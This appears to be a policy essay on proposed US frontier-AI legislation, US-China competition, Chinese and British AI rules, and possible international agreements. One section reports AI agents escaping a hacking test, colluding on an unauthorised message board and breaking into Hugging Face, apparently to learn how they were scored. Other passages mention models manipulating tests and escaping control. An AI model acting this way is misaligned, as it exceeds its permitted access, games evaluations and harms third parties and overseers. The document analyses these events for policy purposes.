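In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) rank the SAFE AI Act highest among the three bills in Congress. Its sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test each model before anyone used it, even internally. Each model would have to meet government standards. This would solve much of the problem METR has with access and authority. Developers would also be liable if their models took unintended actions against other people.

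SAFE would be the first bill to deal with pacing. CAISI, the government's testing centre, could make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources they put into development, and could require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Such a condition would also affect the race to build better models internally. Hashim and colleagues object mainly to the 18-month wait before most of the bill applies. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those duties would begin in July 2028. By comparison, Anthropic's models were arriving weeks apart in the summer of 2026. Regulators need time to write standards and hire staff, as the FDA's backlog showed, but using emergency powers without standards in the meantime would leave officials deciding case by case.

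Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, in which nobody could release an advanced model without approval. Hashim and colleagues describe it as formalising what the Trump administration already does, though the White House would deny that. A statute would add a legal standard for developers to meet and a duty for officials to apply it. Targeted News Service dates the bill to 3 December, so it had barely begun to move through Congress.

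Alder's failed pathogen test would have different consequences under these proposals. MONITOR would keep the model off the market until Alder showed that it was safe enough. Under SAFE, government evaluators would see the failure before Alder's staff began using the model, and it would be judged against a published standard. Under FRONTIER, an assessor would have to judge the danger imminent and the Secretary would have to sign an order. Even MONITOR would be binding only if officials could not use Birch's lead as a reason to waive its standard.

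### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic showed its own bill to members of Congress in confidence before *Politico* published it on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk that it would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

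The numbers were not new, since SB 53 and FRONTIER contain the same ones. California uses them to define the risks a company must plan for and report, while Anthropic's draft uses them to set the point below which the government may not act. The requirement that a disaster be "imminent" is harder to meet. Alder's model helps novices plan the production of a pathogen, but a novice would still need materials, a laboratory and months of work, so a judge could accept all of Alder's test results and still find that no disaster was imminent.

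The Commerce Department would have to convince that judge, who would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The judge would also have to consider the harm that a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale.

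The draft would let evaluators certify themselves and take payment from the companies they evaluate, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected them to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Steamboat inspectors, who lived on fees from the boat owners, had a similar incentive. The Commerce Department could never set standards for the evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, and states could no longer fill the gap because the draft would override their frontier AI laws. Hashim does credit the draft with better rules than FRONTIER's on security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

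Anthropic defended the bill as "sensible policies" that it had promoted since June. Within days, the company planned to rewrite part of it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthropic's head of federal affairs called the wording on state laws "not precise enough".

### Why companies ask for rules

Companies in a race have good reason to want a law that binds all of them. In the two-lab game with a low D, Alder gains nothing by testing alone, but it does better if both labs must test. Schiff, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), is glad that the biggest AI companies are "clamoring for regulation", and argues that only legislation can extend independent monitoring to all of them. Anthropic's safety policy is based on the same reasoning.

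A company can also want a law because it expects to influence what the law requires. The clauses it would need can help distinguish this motive from wanting to escape a race. To escape one, Alder needs a rule that will certainly stop Birch from rushing. It does not need a high barrier to government action, which would protect Birch too. Anthropic's draft would cover its rivals, but Birch could still rush unless the Commerce Department won in court, so the prisoner's dilemma would remain mostly intact. By this test, the draft looks more like protection from the government than a way out of the race.

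Anthropic had reason to want that protection after the June export controls, and Hashim traces the draft to the company's experience of a "capricious executive branch". FRONTIER's sponsors offered a more balanced remedy for the same problem. Their July version would make emergency orders the only way the federal government could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, but it would leave the decision with the Secretary. Officials could perhaps still have used export controls by citing foreign intelligence services rather than catastrophic risk.

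OpenAI's record on regulation is mixed. Sam Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable models. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which was closer to licensing than anything California has since enacted. Hashim and colleagues report that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have now called for standards to keep people in control as AI approaches superintelligence. Brockman has also been one of the largest donors to a political fund that campaigns against strict state laws. These positions are compatible if OpenAI wants one national rule rather than fifty state rules, but much would then depend on how strict the national rule is.

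Whatever a company's motive, lawmakers can borrow its idea without borrowing its text, and the backlash against Anthropic's draft suggests that some will.

### Why Congress had not acted

The Institute for Law & AI recounts that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill that would override state AI laws. Trahan finally agreed, and wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her. Under the deal, companies would get one set of rules instead of several, and in return the federal government would start regulating frontier models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the June draft did too little about the dangers. The House Democrats' commission on AI came out against the draft within hours.

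The dispute over preempting state AI laws dates back to at least July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Preemption is hard to accept when the federal rule is weak, because it can leave people with less protection than before. A strong federal rule makes preemption easier to defend but gives companies less to gain from it. In November 2026 the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. By December none of the three main bills overrode stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues consider this a remarkable change, but it loses votes. Trahan was still talking to Obernolte, who had not signed on to her revised bill, and SAFE had one Republican sponsor.

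Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report of its terms. The bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block certain unsafe models, allow companies to appeal to a federal court, and override state AI laws. The senators disagreed about who would run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Unlike METR, those experts would not depend on a company's goodwill.

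Cruz had cancelled a committee session on the bill before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. On 29 September he said "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*), so the committee could not take it up before the November election, which he said frustrated him. He objected to the lack of a deal, not to the power to block models, which was among the terms he was negotiating.

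The House bill had made no more progress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it went to two committees on 23 July and lists no further action by early September. The White House was another obstacle. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described it as sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, and the White House's September accord gave members of Congress who shared this view a reason to wait. Any bill not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses with the current Congress, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Hashim expects Democrats to control the next Congress, which should help the stricter bills, but Trump could still veto them.

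### Campaign money and public opinion

Both sides have spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a fund backed by Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light national rules over a patchwork of state ones. One of its early targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Hashim and colleagues cite an investigation that found AI money in 2028 will far exceed what donors spent on the 2026 midterms.

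It is hard to tell how much this money delayed legislation. A well-funded threat to one legislator can make others cautious in ways that voting records don't show. But testing and state laws, the two obstacles the Senate negotiators described, would have divided them anyway. The December bills also became stricter after an election in which the industry had spent heavily.

Voters mostly favour rules. In spring 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. The question is better worded than those in most such polls because it includes a trade-off, but it combines safety with data security, so some respondents may have been thinking about their privacy, and "rules" could mean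 anything from SB 53 to a licence. The poll also predates Mythos. A poll that Hashim and colleagues published in December 2026 found that voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown. The Future of Life Institute's poll of Republican voters is consistent with these results.

Such majorities have not been enough to pass a law, perhaps because few people choose a candidate based on this issue. Most of the 80 per cent will never hear of a particular bill, but a company that stands to lose billions from it will follow it closely.

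### The break-in at Hugging Face and California's suit

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face's systems, which gave legislators a concrete case. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

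Jacobs mentioned models that break out of test environments when she introduced SAFE, and Schiff wrote of researchers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". According to Hashim, a summer of such incidents, along with warnings from employees, made stronger bills politically possible. As with Elixir Sulfanilamide, reformers already had a draft bill when the accident happened, and the accident led to a stricter one. Congress passed the drug law about eight months after the Elixir deaths. By early December, less than five months had passed since the break-in, so it is too soon to conclude that the incident failed to trigger legislation.

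MONITOR's approval requirement might not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI had not released these agents. SAFE would bring in government evaluators before internal deployment, but these agents escaped during an evaluation, so the evaluators would first need rules for running tests securely. FRONTIER would have required OpenAI to report the loss of control and allowed the Secretary to suspend internal use of the model if the danger was imminent. Anthropic's draft is otherwise weaker, but its containment rules address the problem most directly.

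California sued OpenAI on 16 November, before Congress had acted, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. The suit relies on liability after the harm, which seems to suit this case quite well under Shavell's four factors. Investigators traced the attack to one company, OpenAI can afford to pay for the damage, and it knew far more about its agents than any official did. A suit can also force a company to produce internal records that outsiders would otherwise never see. If California wins, every developer will have a reason to seal its test environments properly, even if no regulator has thought to require it.

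But the suit arrived four months after the attack, and a judgment could take years. Meanwhile, developers will replace their models many times without knowing exactly what the court will require of them. If the agents had shut down hospitals or released a pathogen, OpenAI might have been unable to pay the damages, and no judgment could have undone the deaths. SAFE would use tests before deployment for irreparable harms and liability for the rest.

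## Rivalry between states

Many opponents of a safety condition accept that it could make American models safer. They reject it because they expect a country that stops to test its models to lose to one that does not. Their argument has three steps:

1. Safety checks delay American models and so reduce the country's lead over China.
2. The country that leads in AI will gain decisive economic and military power.
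3. China will not wait while American companies run their tests.

President Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" in a post that Mills quotes, and repeated that he would not slow AI down. In May, he cancelled the signing of his executive order for much the same reason. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Three months later, a *New York Times* interviewer asked him whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, and gave China as the reason: "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?"

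In the worked example of a race, a rule that bound only the domestic labs still lowered the risk of disaster unless the foreign lab was much more careless and had a good chance of winning. But Trump and Vance seem to regard losing as a disaster in itself, so for them the case for such a rule depends heavily on how far ahead American companies are.

### The gap in months

Researchers usually measure the gap between Chinese and American models by taking a Chinese model's score and finding how much earlier an American model first reached it. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, American companies have built every leading model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14.

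CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. It compared models using a method from school examinations, with benchmark tasks as the questions. The method assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI fitted this formula to results from 35 models and converted the abilities to points. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had more than 12 times the odds of solving a given task.

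According to DeepSeek's own results, its model matches American models only two months old, but DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and included two that developers could not have trained on, so its estimate is probably more accurate, even though CAISI works for one of the two competing governments.

A gap in percentages can look much smaller, because all good models get similar scores on easy tests. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference in performance at around 3 per cent. CAISI found a gap of that size on one mathematics competition, where DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100 per cent. On an unpublished software test, they scored 44 and 78 per cent.

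The gap between Chinese and American models also depends on the skill. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, matched an American model from December overall and one from February at hacking. It was therefore about six months behind overall and four months behind at hacking, the skill that most worried the US government.

In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which is work on the parts of a website that users see. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found that Kimi K3 was behind the best American models in cyber tests. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of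 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 real software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, while the best models averaged 20. Kimi K3 still finished the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, though the network had no defenders.

### What a delay of 30 to 90 days would cost

Subtracting a delay from each estimate gives a first answer, if Chinese companies carry on at the same speed:

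| Estimate | Gap | After a 30-day delay | After a 90-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | 7 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| DeepSeek's own benchmarks | 2 months | 1 month | China 1 month ahead |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 overall | 6 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 at hacking | 4 months | 3 months | 1 month |

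American models would stay ahead after a 30-day review by every estimate, and after a 90-day review by every estimate except DeepSeek's. The delay would reduce the American lead only once, rather than with each release, if companies kept training their next models and using the finished ones internally during the review.

A stricter rule could shrink a country's lead much more. Suppose a company may not start its next model until the last one has passed review, and each model takes six months to build. A 90-day review stretches the cycle to nine months, so American progress falls to two-thirds of its old speed. If Chinese companies kept to the old speed, they would erase an eight-month lead in two years. Rules that cover training and internal use restrain a race between companies the most, but they also shrink a country's lead the fastest.

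A gap between rival releases can matter to customers even when it is too short to matter to strategists. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to everyone after 13 days of restrictions, a week before Moonshot released Kimi K3. If the restrictions had lasted 30 days, the public would have had Kimi K3 first. OpenAI would have lost some sales, but Kimi K3 would have been just as weak at hacking.

### Copying and chips

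The table assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that policymakers should ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into two parts. The homegrown part comes from China's own chips, researchers and data. The other part is derived from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

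If half of Chinese progress in the example came from copying American models, Chinese companies would slow to five-sixths of their old speed when American companies slowed to two-thirds of theirs. Closing the eight-month gap would then take four years instead of two. The essay *America First*, which uses a rough estimate by the researcher Gavin Leech, also concludes that slower American progress would probably slow open models elsewhere.

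Nobody has measured how much distillation has helped narrow the gap between American and Chinese models. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an industrial scale. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), reported that one American official considered distillation the main reason for the narrower gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor results on exploits. This is plausible because American companies block many requests for such work, which leaves less of it to copy.

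Limits on distillation reduce the competitive disadvantage that a safety condition creates for the United States. A review before release also helps, because a Chinese company cannot train on the outputs of a model it cannot access.

Chip controls work more slowly. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). According to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), Moonshot expects that losing this access entirely would double the time between its major releases to a year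 or more. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) says the gap could reach nine months. A gap two months longer than Epoch AI's average would leave time for a 60-day review.

But export controls on chips can also make a race more hostile, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, hostility makes teams take more risks. The controls also give China a stronger reason to build its own chips. If it succeeded, the United States could no longer use chip supply as a bargaining tool.

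### Why open weights complicate the comparison

Most of the Chinese models in these comparisons are open-weight, while the best American ones are not. Epoch AI calculates that the leading open-weight models have trailed the leading closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Testers switched off the American companies' outer filters to measure what the models could do, but ordinary customers use the models with those filters on. Anyone who downloads a Chinese model can remove its safeguards. A Chinese model that is four months behind may therefore be more useful to a criminal than the best American one.

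The case for American delay is weaker in one respect if open-weight models catch up quickly. If an open-weight model will have the same hacking ability in four months, a 90-day review leaves the public only one month with the American model before attackers have something similar. Giving defenders early access during the review, as Anthropic did with Mythos, recovers most of that lost time.

Open weights also weaken the idea that one country will win. When Moonshot publishes a model, American companies can run it, study it and copy its methods. China gains influence and customers, but not a monopoly. Chinese companies may also have stronger models than those they publish, since Alibaba now keeps its strongest model closed. American companies hold back models too, so comparing public releases could overstate or understate the gap between the two countries.

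### Whether a lead decides power

A model's rank is a poor measure of national power. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but argued that America's much larger stock of chips mattered more. By Epoch AI's measure, the prediction was premature. The point about chips still holds, because a country needs chips both to train models and to run them for millions of users, and a 90-day review would not reduce America's stock. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in one year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

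Longer leads have not always been decisive either. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, but the Soviet Union still took control of Eastern Europe. Rivalry later weakened American reactor licensing but did not end it.

Unlike bombs, AI could help design its own successors. If it takes over most AI research, a lead of seven months could keep growing until no rival could catch up. This is the most serious version of the national-competition argument, and Anthropic's belief that its models will soon greatly accelerate research makes it harder to dismiss. The same prospect also makes an untested model more dangerous, because a country gains power from such a system only if it can control the system. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) argues on these grounds that winning has to mean building systems that stay under control.

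### What China requires

China already makes companies pass a check before release. Since August 2023, anyone who offers the public in mainland China a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to complete a security assessment and file the algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The process is officially called "filing", but in practice it is approval, because regulators test the service themselves and the company cannot launch until they accept its papers.

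The assessment is largely about content. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks in five groups, beginning with violations of "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system. The other groups cover discrimination, unfair business practices, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and in a sample of 1,000, at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set of questions it ought to answer.

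None of these pass marks measures how well a model can break into a network or help a novice plan the production of a pathogen. Alder's model could pass despite its pathogen problem, or fail because of its answers about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are consistent with this gap in testing. The model refused none of ten tasks that involved developing software exploits, and it answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models did. The rules also don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

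Chinese AI policy has begun to address risks other than content. A government safety framework published in September 2026 added loss of control of AI to the risks it covers. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Such standards could cover training and internal use, which the current filing requirement does not, but the announcement is not binding.

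The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay has no regulatory force, and Thorbecke notes that officials still publicly dismiss such threats as American fearmongering. But its publication suggests that the party's leaders have not ruled out restraint.

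Some Chinese companies have also begun to do more about safety. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 Chinese model releases since 2021, of which only 3.6 per cent came with a published safety report. But in the autumn of 2026, Tencent published an 81-page report that included outside tests for extreme risks, Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its newest model, and Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before releasing the weights in stages. These measures are voluntary, as are the American companies' frameworks.

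The claim that China has no conditions is therefore false, but its conditions do little about the dangers that supporters of an American rule have in mind. They are more useful as evidence against the idea that requiring any check before release means losing the race, since Chinese companies have stayed within about a year of the frontier while complying with one. But a test of 1,000 answers is much less demanding than a test for catastrophic abilities, so this does not show how much a stricter condition would slow Chinese companies down.

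### Britain's refusal to act alone

A smaller country has a different problem, because the companies it would regulate are mostly foreign and could stop selling to it. On 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the British business secretary, rejected a law that would require independent tests of frontier models before release. He told the BBC the danger was that Britain might regulate and then find it had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). He added that rules with nobody to regulate were as bad as players with no rules. He also said the matter was "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

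Officials also worry that the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests models, could lose its early access to American companies' models. The companies give this access voluntarily and might stop if AISI became, or worked for, a regulator.

Three weeks earlier, a committee of MPs had argued the opposite. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British policy, including that no rule requires evidence of safety before release and no power exists to halt deployment. The committee points out that under voluntary cooperation, AISI may not see a model in time, and a company may not act if AISI disagrees with the company's assessment. Its chair, Liam Byrne, replied to Reynolds that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had also just called for independent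 testing before release to become the norm, as in aviation and medicine. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that she compared the more than £2 trillion spent on AI worldwide each year with £80 million for AISI.

Companies sometimes withhold products from markets with strict rules. In 2024 Meta kept a new model out of the European Union and blamed unpredictable regulation. But the leading American developers still sell their models there despite the recall power in the AI Act. Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, so Reynolds's fear is reasonable if the law requires a long and expensive approval process. It is less reasonable if the law only requires companies to give AISI the access most of them already provide.

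Reynolds's better argument, which he made less clearly, is that a British ban would not protect British hospitals from a hacker using the banned model in another country, and would deprive those hospitals of the model for their own defence. The committee's proposals would still help with collecting evidence and reporting incidents, and would give Britain some control over Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

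The British government has not ruled out compulsion. In October it proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). It also wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on technical standards, transparency and independent verification. If several large markets adopted the same test, a company could not escape it by leaving Britain.

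### What an agreement between states would need

The United States and China could remove the fear of losing the AI race by slowing down together, but Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, doubts that they will ever trust each other. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that they agree only on preventing catastrophes neither wants, such as losing control of a system that can copy itself. They would agree in advance on warning signs, and on which kinds of development must slow or stop when those signs appear, rather than negotiate a general speed limit.

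Her examples of warning signs include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate their tests, and unusual jumps in computing power. Some are easier to define than others, since two governments could agree on a number of chips but would probably argue for months about whether a model had tried to manipulate a test. The brake also has to work before the dangerous ability arrives, so it must rely on early signs, which produce more false alarms.

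Verification is the hardest part. Large data centres are visible from space and use enormous amounts of electricity, so each side can roughly estimate the other's computing power, but it is much harder to see what the chips are doing. Wagman thinks embedded evaluators are useful inside a company but do not solve the problem between rivals, and an American company is unlikely to admit a Chinese inspector who might leave with its secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history.

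Wagman thinks an agreement does not need perfect verification if cheating is likely enough to be discovered and the penalty is large enough to deter it. As with the fines in the worked race, the penalty has to be larger if inspectors are likely to miss violations. Fast detection also limits how much the leading country would lose if its rival broke the agreement, so it can risk trying one. If the United States could discover a Chinese breach within two months and resume its own work, it would lose about two months of a seven-month lead.

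China has less room to slow down, and a joint slowdown would keep it in second place. It would probably want something in return, such as access to chips. Stafford and Trager's proposed pact similarly compensates the laggard for giving up a technology. The threat of losing that access could then be the penalty for breaking the agreement. Other countries could help enforce it. The Financial Action Task Force, an international body against money laundering, cannot fine a government, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, which makes banks warier of doing business there.

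### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have agreed on very little of this. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reported that the consultant Paul Triolo expected the talks planned for September 2026 to start with basic terms, such as the definition of a frontier model. At a summit in Washington that month, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Such a channel could stop one country from mistaking an escaped model for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't limit either country's AI development.

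Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi's call for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control. Trump spoke of joint guardrails without giving details. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Thorbecke called this the lowest imaginable bar. Neither government announced a shared test, a means of inspection or a penalty.

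At the same meeting, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The prediction that China will not wait is hard to test while the American president refuses to commit jointly to waiting. Xi's words are also weak evidence that China would wait, since a country that is behind loses nothing by asking the country ahead to slow down. The new chip rule took effect the day the two presidents met, and analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said it could strain the truce.

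Some useful steps do not require a treaty. Thorbecke suggests that companies and researchers in both countries publish more safety research and share information about risks, because each government has its own reasons to fear a system it cannot control. The Communist Party has little desire to let autonomous machines weaken its hold on power. Either country could also adopt a safety condition for its own companies and offer to tighten it if the other did the same.

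If no deal is possible, tilmanr and Schaeffer want American companies to slow down together anyway, while the government tries to stop distillation. The companies' lead over their Chinese competitors limits how long they could do this. With a seven-month lead and no copying, they could halt progress completely for about seven months before Chinese companies caught up, or slow to two-thirds of their old speed for 21 months.
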